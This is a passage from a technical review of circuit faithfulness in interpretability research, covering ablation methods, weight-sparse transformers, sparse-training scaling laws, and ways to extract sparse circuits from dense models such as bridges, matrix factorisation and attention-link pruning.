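A circuit is *sufficient* for a task if it still performs the task when researchers ablate everything outside it. It is *necessary* if the model fails when they ablate the circuit and keep everything else. Arora and colleagues measure sufficiency as

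(circuit's score − score with everything ablated) / (full model's score − score with everything ablated)

If these scores are 4.6 for the circuit, 5 for the full model and 1 with everything ablated, the result is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. Arora and colleagues call this measure faithfulness. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses the same word for how closely a circuit's predicted probabilities match the model's. Both measures compare only outputs, so a circuit can score well on them without following the same steps as the full model.

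Suppose three nodes affect how strongly a model prefers "she" to "he" after a woman's name. Node A adds 2 to the preference, B adds 3 and C subtracts 4. After a man's name, each effect has the opposite sign.

| Active nodes | Preference for the right word | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C (full model) | +1 | Right |
| B | +3 | Right |
| A and C | −2 | Wrong |
| B and C | −1 | Wrong |

B is sufficient on its own, and the model fails without it, so a search for a small circuit with a low loss would choose B. But the full model also needs A, which this circuit omits. The search does not reveal the need for A because it removes A and C together, so B never has to outweigh C.

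### Masks over random networks

A mask search can even produce an accurate classifier from a network whose weights were never trained. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) gave image classifiers random weights and trained only a mask, which kept some weights and set the rest to zero. A digit classifier reached 95.3% accuracy this way, compared with 97.7% for the same network with trained weights and about 10% for guessing. When the remaining weights were scaled up to compensate for the missing ones, it reached 97.8%. Zhou, Lan and colleagues conclude that choosing which weights to keep is itself a form of training.

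Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, kept 30% of the random weights in a large image classifier. The resulting subnetwork matched the 73.3% ImageNet accuracy of a trained ResNet-34 of about the same size. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, found subnetworks that translate text. With word representations from a trained model, the best subnetwork reached 98% of a small trained transformer's score on one benchmark.

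Ramanujan and colleagues explain these results by counting subnetworks. If each subnetwork has a chance q of working and there are S subnetworks, the chance that none works is about (1 − q)^S. If q is one in a million and S is ten million, that chance is about 0.005%. A network with only 100 weights has about 10²⁹ subnetworks that keep half the weights. The formula ignores the overlap between subnetworks, so it gives only a rough estimate.

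Searching for a circuit involves far fewer choices than searching for a mask. A mask over the digit classifier's 266,000 weights requires 266,000 yes-or-no choices, while picking 30 nodes out of 10,000 is equivalent to about 291 such choices. But the tasks studied with circuits are also much simpler than classifying digits, and often involve choosing between two words.

In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) searched the language model BERT for subnetworks that perform three language tasks. They then repeated the search after resetting some or all of BERT's weights to random values, to measure how much the search finds in the trained model beyond what it can build from random weights.

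| Task (score out of 100) | Trained BERT | Layers reset, word representations kept | Everything reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying parts of speech | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Working out sentence structure | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Recognising names | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |

The search finds much more in the trained model than in a random one on the last two tasks, so it detects things BERT has learned. The gap is small for parts of speech when the word representations remain, probably because many words have the same part of speech wherever they occur. A high score therefore means little without a random model's score for comparison.

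Comparing a circuit with random circuits is a weaker control. All 75 circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* beat 100 random sets of edges of the same size, but a circuit built by the search would probably pass this test too, because the random sets are not optimised for the task.

### Testing circuits from weight-sparse models

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) tested whether this problem affects weight-sparse language models. Drori trained one dense and three sparse two-layer transformers on simple stories, then extracted circuits with a method close to Gao and colleagues'. In the three tasks, the models had to choose between "he" and "she" to match a name, between "him" and "her" in a sentence with two names, and between a question mark and a full stop.

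Drori's results mostly support Gao and colleagues' main finding that sparse models have smaller circuits than dense ones at the same task loss. All three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on both pronoun tasks, but only two did on the punctuation task, and by a smaller margin. Drori counted nodes rather than edges, so the difference is not just an effect of counting connections. However, the models had different numbers of nonzero weights, from 0.5 to 1.4 million.

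The circuits often did not match the models they came from, even though they also looked readable. In one test, Drori changed the pronoun task so that the required next word was "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's, so "when leo went to the woods," had to continue with "is". A model would not learn this rule from ordinary stories, yet a circuit of about 30 nodes followed it with more than 95% accuracy. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes. The model presumably represents the gender of names already, so the search only had to connect that information to the wrong words.

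The search can also drop an important attention pattern. In the circuit for "he" and "she", the head that normally attends mostly to the name attends equally to every token, because the search kept none of its queries or keys. The circuit still works because the head's remaining values are large for names and close to zero for other words. If "when leo ran to the beach," has seven tokens, the name receives only a seventh of the attention, but the other six tokens add almost nothing to the head's output. Someone who read only the circuit would not learn that the head normally attends mostly to the name.

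Some nodes also behaved differently in the circuit and the full model. One was negative for women's names in the circuit but positive for men's names in the full model. Another detected questions in the circuit, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence did not show whether the sentence was a question. Labels based on a node's activations in the circuit can therefore be wrong for the full model.

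### Two rules that fit the same prompts

The sentences with two names show how a circuit can give the right answers by the wrong rule. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first name. Every prompt that Drori used for the search had one man's name and one woman's, so two rules fitted equally well:

| First name | Second name | Right word | Match the first name | Choose the opposite of the second name |
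|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | Mia | him | him | him |
| Rita | Alex | her | her | her |
| Leo | Alex | him | him | her |
| Rita | Mia | her | her | him |

The search used only prompts like those in the top two rows. The rules give different answers in the bottom two rows, where both names have the same gender. On such prompts, the full model gave the right word an average probability of 81%, compared with 89% when the names had opposite genders, so it must rely mainly on the first name.

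Drori ran the search 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right word a probability close to zero on same-gender prompts, which means they used the second name. Others used the first name, so the explanation a researcher reaches can depend on the random starting point. Adding same-gender prompts to the search would rule out this mistake, but only because Drori knew to look for it.

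Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found similar failures without searching for a circuit. They trained small transformers to match brackets, then reduced the keys and queries in one layer to as few as four dimensions. The simplified models made nearly the same predictions as the originals on familiar bracket patterns, but often differed from them on new patterns, where the originals were almost always right.

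A different simplification made each token attend only to the token with the highest score. This slightly improved accuracy on brackets nested more deeply than any in training. So a simplified model can make the original look worse or better at generalising than it is.

The problem also appeared in models trained on Java code. Simplifying one attention head that seems to copy earlier words left 75% of the correct predictions for repeated words unchanged in Java, but as few as 61% in other programming languages.

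### How LayerNorm amplifies a small circuit

A small circuit can perform better than it should because LayerNorm amplifies whatever ablation leaves behind. Suppose 20 nodes each add 0.1 to the signal for the right word, and the whole residual stream has size 10. LayerNorm divides by the size of the stream, so the total signal of 2 becomes 0.2. If a circuit keeps only four of these nodes and ablation shrinks the stream to size 1, the signal after LayerNorm is 0.4, twice that of the full model.

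| | Signal | Size LayerNorm divides by | Signal after LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 2.0 | 10 | 0.20 |
| Circuit | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Circuit with frozen scale | 0.4 | 10 | 0.04 |

The circuit has a fifth of the useful nodes but ends up with twice the signal. To prevent this, researchers can *freeze* the scale by running the full model on the same text, recording the number LayerNorm divides by, and using it in the circuit.

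Freezing the scale removes one distortion but does not make a circuit faithful. When Drori froze it, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. In the sparse model with 3,072 channels, freezing also led to circuits that did better on same-gender prompts. In the model with 1,024 channels they did worse, which surprised Drori, who thought an unlucky choice of search settings might be the cause.

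After choosing the nodes, Gao and colleagues' search also adjusts the scale and offset of the circuit's output scores to lower the loss, which can strengthen a weak signal. They are not sure whether this adjustment is justified in general.

### Zero ablation and mean ablation

Drori found that zero ablation gave smaller circuits than mean ablation in almost every case, though a researcher who commented on Drori's post had generally found the opposite. Drori's result is unexpected because zero ablation can force a circuit to include nodes that only supply a constant. If a node's activation is always close to 5, mean ablation leaves that constant in place for later nodes, but zero ablation removes it. LayerNorm may explain the result, because setting activations to zero can shrink the residual stream more than setting them to their averages.

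Drori tested faithfulness with zero ablation, whereas Gao and colleagues used mean ablation, so the failures may be less common in Gao and colleagues' circuits. Drori suspects that mean ablation would have given more faithful circuits, but the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would then have needed about 100 nodes.

The choice of ablation can reverse a result. *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes a circuit for refusing harmful requests. The circuit recovered 85% of the model's tendency to refuse when the researchers replaced activations outside it with those from contrasting prompts. When they instead isolated the circuit from the rest of the model, its behaviour shifted towards complying.

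They also used ten methods to rank the parts of a Llama model and decide which to prune. Methods whose circuits did better with replaced activations tended to preserve less of the model's accuracy after pruning (rank correlation −0.78). This was one test on one model, but it is a reason not to assume that such a circuit contains the parts the model needs most.

### Evidence that some circuits are real

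Removing one of Gao and colleagues' circuits severely damages the model's performance on the task, which shows that the full model uses at least part of the circuit. This test does not show that the circuit is complete, as the example with nodes A, B and C illustrates, or that it is the only one.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes two circuits in GPT-2 for choosing which of two names should end a sentence. Each was 100% accurate, although they shared only 96 of 2,351 edges. Removing either circuit reduced accuracy to about 46%, close to guessing, even though more than 90% of the other circuit's edges remained.

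Chen and colleagues conclude that a model can perform the same task through several mechanisms. Another possible explanation is that the search assembles circuits that the model does not use in that form, which can happen in random networks. A weight-sparse model may offer fewer alternatives than a dense model such as GPT-2 because it has fewer connections.

Correct predictions about the full model are stronger evidence. Gao and colleagues, for example, correctly predicted from their bracket circuit that the model would make mistakes on long lists. If the circuit were only an artefact of the search, it would be unlikely to lead to such a specific correct prediction. The researchers also checked their explanations by changing individual activations. These results are good evidence for the bracket circuit, but not for every circuit that the search returns.

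Drori attributes the failures to the pruning algorithm and says they are little evidence about whether training with sparse weights is promising. A sparse model may contain a readable circuit that the algorithm misses. But Gao and colleagues use the same kind of algorithm to measure how interpretable their models are, so its flaws also make the 16-fold difference in circuit size less certain.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoid the problem by explaining single weights across all kinds of text instead of searching for circuits.

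### Stricter tests

*Causal scrubbing* is a stricter test of an explanation. It has two conditions:

- If an explanation treats two activations of a node as having the same meaning, swapping them should not affect performance.
- If it treats a node as irrelevant, replacing the node's activation with one from any other text should not affect performance.

Suppose a node is said to indicate that the text is inside a double-quoted string. The first condition requires that the node's activation from one such string also works in another. The second condition is harder to meet than mean ablation. If an irrelevant node is −1 on half of all texts and +1 on the other half, mean ablation sets it to a harmless 0, but using its activations from other texts adds noise, and the circuit must still work despite that noise.

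Gao and colleagues accept that their circuits do not fully meet either condition. They defend mean ablation by arguing that unusual activations should harm performance much more often than help it. That is reasonable for nodes chosen at random, but a search selects for the combinations that help.

They also found that swapping activations between paired prompts can miss part of a circuit. In their task about a variable's type, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping activations leaves the name unchanged and the test misses the nodes that copy it.

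Drori checked whether circuits included the 20 nodes whose removal most damaged the full model's performance. All the circuits did poorly on this test, but many of the missing nodes seemed only to keep activations in their usual range. Drori therefore doubts that the test is the right measure of faithfulness, and thinks causal scrubbing may be too strict.

In a comment on Drori's post, another researcher suggests *adversarial ablation*. After the first search chooses a circuit, a second search chooses which of the other nodes to ablate to make the loss as high as possible. In the example with three nodes, it would ablate A and leave C active, so the circuit with only B would fail. The smallest circuit that passes contains A and B, which gives a preference of 5 when C is ablated and 1 when it is active. The second search has to make the same choice for a whole batch of prompts, because otherwise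 it could exploit random noise in each prompt to make even a faithful circuit fail.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use this idea to split a model's weights into simple components. The components that matter for a given input should reproduce the model's output regardless of which others are present. With 20 other components, there are more than a million combinations to check. An earlier method tested random combinations, while theirs searches for the one that most disrupts the output. They applied their method to a language model with 67 million weights.

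### What would settle the matter

Drori proposes finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the circuit search to satisfy it, and checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. Researchers could run this check on sparse and dense models that predict text equally well. They would search for circuits under adversarial ablation and, as Zhang did for vision transformers, compare circuits that agree equally well with their full models.

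The experiment needs two controls. One runs the same search on copies of the models with random weights, and the other runs it on nonsense tasks. If the search finds similarly small circuits in either case, a small circuit is not evidence that the model has learned the task in a simple way.

Researchers would also test each circuit on kinds of prompts not used in the search, including ones where the full model makes mistakes, which a faithful circuit should reproduce. If circuits from sparse models pass these tests and are still much smaller than those from dense models, sparse training simplifies the computation. If they must be enlarged to the size of the dense models' circuits to pass, the original difference in size came mostly from the search.

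## Cost, scale and applying sparsity to existing models

Even if circuits from weight-sparse models turn out to be faithful, the models need too much computation to replace ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues estimate that a weight-sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of equal ability. Researchers have therefore also looked for ways to extract sparse circuits from existing dense models.

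### Why scattered zeros save so little

A computer can in principle skip any multiplication by zero, but the GPUs that run most neural networks get nearly all their speed from tensor cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on its tensor cores and about 60 trillion on the rest of the chip. Scattered nonzero weights do not form blocks, so a program must either process the zeros too or skip them on the rest of the chip, which is about 16 times slower. Gao and colleagues found that skipping the zeros is faster only when fewer than about 1% of the weights are nonzero.

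Storing a sparse matrix also requires recording where its nonzero weights are. Suppose half of 1,000 weights are zero and each weight takes 16 bits. Storing all of them takes 16,000 bits, and so does storing only the 500 nonzero weights with a 16-bit position for each. Using a single bit to mark each of the 1,000 places as zero or nonzero instead reduces the total to 9,000 bits, but the chip then has to work out the positions before it can multiply. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models*, found that on GPUs with fast memory, the data arrives faster than the chip can do this decoding.

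Lu and colleagues' solution builds on the 2:4 pattern, which tensor cores can accelerate. If half the weights are zero at random, about 5 in 16 groups of four have more than the two nonzero weights the pattern allows. The solution moves the surplus, about 18% of the nonzero weights, into free places in other groups. To save space, it records the position of each moved weight as its distance from the previous one. At 50% sparsity, this was faster than dense multiplication on an H100 when the model processed 16 or 32 texts at once. For one text at a time, Macko and Boža (2025), in *MACKO*, had already made Llama-2-7B 1.5 times faster after Wanda removed half its weights. Even with specialised software, removing half the weights does not double the speed.

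Training is harder to speed up than running a finished model. Gao and colleagues' method starts with a dense model and gradually makes it sparse, and it needs a gradient and two running averages for every weight, including those at zero. They did not use sparse software for training because rebuilding their code around it would have slowed their experiments. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, training a model with 20 million nonzero weights therefore takes memory and computation for 20 billion weights.

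So far, Gao and colleagues have kept models interpretable only up to tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think better software could make weight-sparse models considerably more efficient, but they do not expect them ever to be as efficient as dense ones. A chip that can send any weight to any multiplier needs extra wiring, which leaves less room for arithmetic.

### Scaling laws for sparse training

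A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*, fitted one to 160 training runs of image and language models, with up to 87.5% of the weights removed by magnitude during training:

loss = (a(1 − S)^b + c) / N^d + (e/D)^f + g

Here S is the sparsity level, N is the number of nonzero weights, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. Sparsity appears only in the first term, so under this formula its benefit does not depend on the amount of data. However, the models saw mostly new data throughout training, so they had little opportunity to overfit.

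The second column of the table gives the size of a dense model that would match a sparse one with a million nonzero weights. The last two columns follow from that size, assuming the hardware cannot skip zeros.

| Sparsity level | Equally good dense model | Weights the hardware processes | Computation relative to the dense model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 million | 2 million | 1.25 times |
| 75% | 2.2 million | 4 million | 1.8 times |
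| 87.5% | 2.6 million | 8 million | 3 times |

A nonzero weight in a sparse model is thus worth more than a weight in a dense model, but the advantage grows more slowly than the number of zeros. At 99.9% sparsity, a model with a billion weights has a million nonzero ones. If these were worth 1 million to 10 million dense weights, the sparse model would need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an equally capable dense model, which is the range Gao and colleagues report.

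Hardware-friendly sparsity patterns lose some of the benefit at higher sparsity. Frantar and colleagues found that allowing two nonzero weights in each group of four gave nearly the same advantage as 50% sparsity without a pattern. When only one was allowed, a million nonzero weights performed as well as 1.62 million dense ones, compared with 2.2 million when the zeros could be anywhere.

The case for sparsity also depends on how long training lasts. For language models, 50% sparsity became the best choice at less than three times the training length that is most efficient for a dense model if the hardware can skip zeros, and at about 70 times that length if it cannot. Longer training favours sparsity because a dense model of fixed size gains less and less from it, so the computation is eventually better used on a larger model that ends up with the same number of nonzero weights.

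Later work supports sparse training as a way to make the finished model smaller. Jin and colleagues, whose scaling law uses the average number of weights over training, found that models with 20–80% sparsity could match the loss of the dense model they started from using the same amount of computation. They got near-optimal results by starting to prune after a quarter of the computation and stopping after three quarters. But they counted only operations on nonzero weights, while their software still processed the zeros, so the match in computation is theoretical.

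*When Data Is Scarce* (2026) examines what happens when text runs out and a model has to read the same text repeatedly. Its 500 training runs used SET-style removal and regrowth, with up to 960 million nonzero weights. In the fitted law, R passes through the text after the first are worth

R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))

passes through new text of the same length. The constant R* is 4.4 for a dense model and about 6.9 at 50% sparsity. Sixteen passes in total are therefore worth about 5.3 passes through new text for the dense model and 7.1 for the sparse one.

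The formula also predicts the lowest loss that any model could reach with a fixed amount of text, regardless of its size or the number of passes over the text. This predicted loss was lowest at 45–50% sparsity, so sparse models should generalise somewhat better than even the best dense model when data are limited. This is stronger evidence for a benefit than comparisons at a fixed number of nonzero weights, in which the sparse model is also wider. But it is a prediction from a fitted curve and does not show that the sparse models learned more general features.

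Under the law, 60–75% sparsity is best if the only aim is to match the best dense model with as little computation as possible. With 1.3 billion tokens of text, a sparse model with 0.68 billion nonzero weights should match a dense model with 2.6 billion weights using about an eighth of the computation. Current software often achieves less than this theoretical saving.

These results look far better than those of Gao and colleagues mainly because the sparsity is moderate. A neuron with 2,048 possible inputs keeps about 1,000 of them at 50% sparsity, far too many for a person to follow, and about two at 99.9%. The scaling studies used sparsity levels chosen for efficiency and did not examine circuits. The sparse models that use compute efficiently may therefore not be the ones people can interpret.

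### Bridges between a sparse and a dense model

To apply sparsity to existing models, Gao and colleagues train a weight-sparse model alongside an already trained dense one. The two have the same number of layers. Before each attention and MLP block, a *bridge* translates between their activations. Its encoder f converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and its decoder g does the reverse. Both are linear maps, but the encoder also sets all but its largest outputs to zero.

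If d and s are the dense and sparse activations at one bridge, training tries to lower four kinds of loss:

- The sparse model's ordinary loss on predicting the next token.
- The translation error, which is the squared difference between f(d) and s plus that between g(s) and d, each adjusted for the size of the activations.
- KL(dense model's prediction, prediction after switching from dense to sparse). The dense model runs up to the bridge, and the sparse model continues from f(d).
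- KL(dense model's prediction, prediction after switching from sparse to dense). The sparse model runs up to the bridge, and the dense model continues from g(s).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The KL terms matter because a translation with a small squared error can still lose a detail that later layers need. Ideally, the combined model would work with any mixture of sparse and dense blocks. A four-layer model has eight blocks and so 256 mixtures, but the researchers train only on those that switch once between sparse and dense.

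The researchers tested bridges on a four-layer dense model by changing one channel in the sparse model and translating the change into the dense model's activations. In the first test, the text contained a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They calculated how much the sparse model's "quote type" channel would change if the opening mark were single, multiplied the difference by that channel's weights in the bridge, and added the result to the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply.

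The second test used a channel that is strongly negative on Python lines that start with words such as "if" or "while" and so end in a colon. The text ended in "return True", which should be followed by a new line instead. Setting the channel to its value for "while True" made the dense model more likely to predict a colon, though the effect was weaker than in the first test.

These results show that a channel in the sparse model can correspond to a direction that affects the dense model's predictions, but not that the two models compute the quote type in the same way. Subtracting the dense model's activations on two such prompts might also give a direction that changes the answer, without any sparse model. A circuit found with bridges describes the sparse model, and whether it also describes the dense model depends on how well the bridges match the two computations.

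### Splitting each weight matrix into two sparse ones

Adding intermediate units can greatly reduce the number of connections needed to represent some dense matrices. If each of ten inputs affects each of ten outputs by the same amount, linking them directly takes 100 connections. Linking them through one intermediate unit takes 20, ten in and ten out. Weights in real models are less regular, but the same method can approximate them.

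Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, apply it to finished models. They replace a weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices, A and B, by minimising

the average of ‖hW − hAB‖² over sample activations h, with at most K nonzero weights in A and B together

SparseGPT minimises the same kind of error, but it can only delete or adjust existing connections. Factorising into A and B introduces intermediate units, each connected to a few inputs by a column of A and to a few outputs by a row of B. Finding the best A and B is impractical, so the method holds one matrix fixed while it improves the other, keeps only the allowed number of weights, and then switches the two matrices' roles.

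The method needs little data because it fits each matrix separately. For one matrix in GPT-2 Small, a few thousand tokens were enough to reach a low error, while methods that train a replacement, such as transcoders, needed about a million. Yan and colleagues also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in that model. Because the errors from each matrix added up, the researchers trained the nonzero weights further while keeping their positions fixed. For comparison, they trained a weight-sparse model from scratch with about the same number of nonzero weights.

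| Model, with 26.8 million nonzero weights | Tokens used | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Split matrices | 4.2 million | 3.90 |
| Split matrices, then further training | 20.6 million | 3.44 |
| Sparse training from scratch | 2,884 million | 3.45 |

The split model used less than 1% as many tokens as sparse training, but that count excludes the text used in GPT-2's original training, so the reduction applies to someone who already has a dense model. Sparsity was also only about 68% in this comparison, far below the level in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models.

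Yan and colleagues then looked for circuits in four tasks, such as choosing a pronoun to match a name and predicting a number larger than an earlier one. When they replaced a single matrix, their circuits needed fewer connections than transcoder circuits to reach the same performance. Part of this advantage follows from the design of transcoders, whose units can connect to every channel. Splitting W exactly into two dense matrices also gave circuits with more connections than the sparse method, so the advantage came from sparsity and not from splitting alone. When they replaced all 48 matrices, their circuits were about as good on two tasks as those from sparse training, and better on the other two.

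The largest test used Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, and again the circuits had fewer connections. The experiment replaced only one matrix in one layer, so although it shows that the method can handle a matrix from a large model, it doesn't show that the method can simplify a whole large model.

It is also unclear how easy the new units are to understand. The researchers tried to interpret six important units from the number task in GPT-2, and four seemed to concern numbers, quantities or measurements. No single set of units is the right one, because a different sample of text or starting point can produce different units.

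The circuits describe an approximate replacement for the original model, since AB is not exactly W. The replacement stays closer to the original than a bridged sparse model does, because it keeps the same layers and each new pair of matrices replaces one original matrix. In one test, the researchers used a unit's input weights to edit the original matrix. On the prompt "The opposite of up is", the edit raised the score of "down" relative to "left" and barely changed the predictions on seven unrelated prompts. Researchers can therefore sometimes use units from the replacement to work out how to change the original.

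### Removing attention links

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, limit a different kind of connection. In ordinary attention, every token receives at least a little information from every earlier one. Their method gives each of these links a random gate, which is open with probability sigmoid(q·k), where q is the receiving token's query and k is the sending token's key. A closed gate blocks the link completely. Further training of the finished model then minimises

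the expected number of open gates, subject to loss ≤ τ

where τ is a target close to the original loss. While the loss is below the target, training puts more weight on closing gates. When the loss rises above it, training puts more weight on predicting text.

| Model | Original loss | Target loss | Links kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo, 7 billion weights | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

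Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets, and OLMo largely kept its scores on standard tests. In GPT-2, the average head has far less than one link per token, so most tokens receive nothing from most heads.

The circuits also became smaller. To explain 90% of a model's preference for the right answer, Draye and colleagues needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer attention heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links between tokens. Copying a sequence of letters in GPT-2 took nine heads instead of 61, and each mostly attended to the token a fixed distance back. In the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried most of the effect of "large" on the answer "small", compared with more than 40 in the original model.

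This is the only one of these methods that has simplified a whole model with billions of weights, but it does not make the weights sparse. The open links change with the text, as active neurons do in an activation-sparse model, and the MLP neurons are as densely connected as before. The circuits are those of the modified model, which may have learned to do some tasks differently from the original during the extra training. That matters less if people use the modified model instead of the original, which is realistic because it performs almost as well.

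### Parameter decomposition

*Parameter decomposition* looks for parts of a model that are needed on few inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues' method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple components and learns to predict which ones matter for each input. A component that connects every input to every output may still be easy to study if it matters only for, say, closing brackets. In Sparse Weight Decomposition, by contrast, each unit has few connections but may be active on almost any text.

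Parameter decomposition aims to describe the original model itself, since its components have to add up to the original weights. Its success depends on how accurately they add up and how well the method predicts which ones matter. Yan and colleagues could not get the original version of the method to match GPT-2's loss closely enough to compare circuits. A modified version did match it, but its circuits had more connections than Yan and colleagues' own circuits. Counting connections puts parameter decomposition at a disadvantage because the method does not try to reduce their number.

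### Two hopes for larger models

Gao and colleagues hope to build a series of sparse models up to about GPT-3's level and learn which patterns recur in their circuits, so that researchers know what to look for in larger models. They do not expect to fully understand the most capable models by making them weight-sparse. Bridges could link the sparse models to dense ones and help explain superposition and interference weights.

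Progress towards this has been limited. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still described going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as a challenge. The sparse model that Yan and colleagues trained for comparison has 26.8 million nonzero weights, which is within the range that Gao and colleagues had already reached. If the present ratio held, a sparse model as capable as GPT-3 would need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense one.

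The second hope is to understand only a part of a model that matters for safety. Researchers would train a bridged sparse model only on text that involves deception, refusal or the pursuit of goals. The resulting circuits could support a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe to use. This would take fewer resources than explaining everything a large model does.

Researchers have published tools that could help with this, but have mostly tested them on simple tasks. Gao and colleagues used their bridges to change quotation marks and colons, and Yan and colleagues studied pronouns and numbers. The refusal circuit in *CircuitKIT* came from an ordinary dense model, and the effect of isolating it depended on the kind of ablation. Yan and colleagues warn that their tests do not guarantee that a circuit covers rare cases that matter for safety.

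Training on narrow text could make that problem worse. Drori's circuits matched a pronoun to the wrong name because the prompts never distinguished between two possible rules. A sparse model trained only on examples of refusal could likewise match the dense model on those examples by following a different rule, and so mislead researchers about when the dense model would comply. Researchers could test for this by using the sparse model to predict how the dense model will answer new kinds of harmful request, then running the dense model on those requests.
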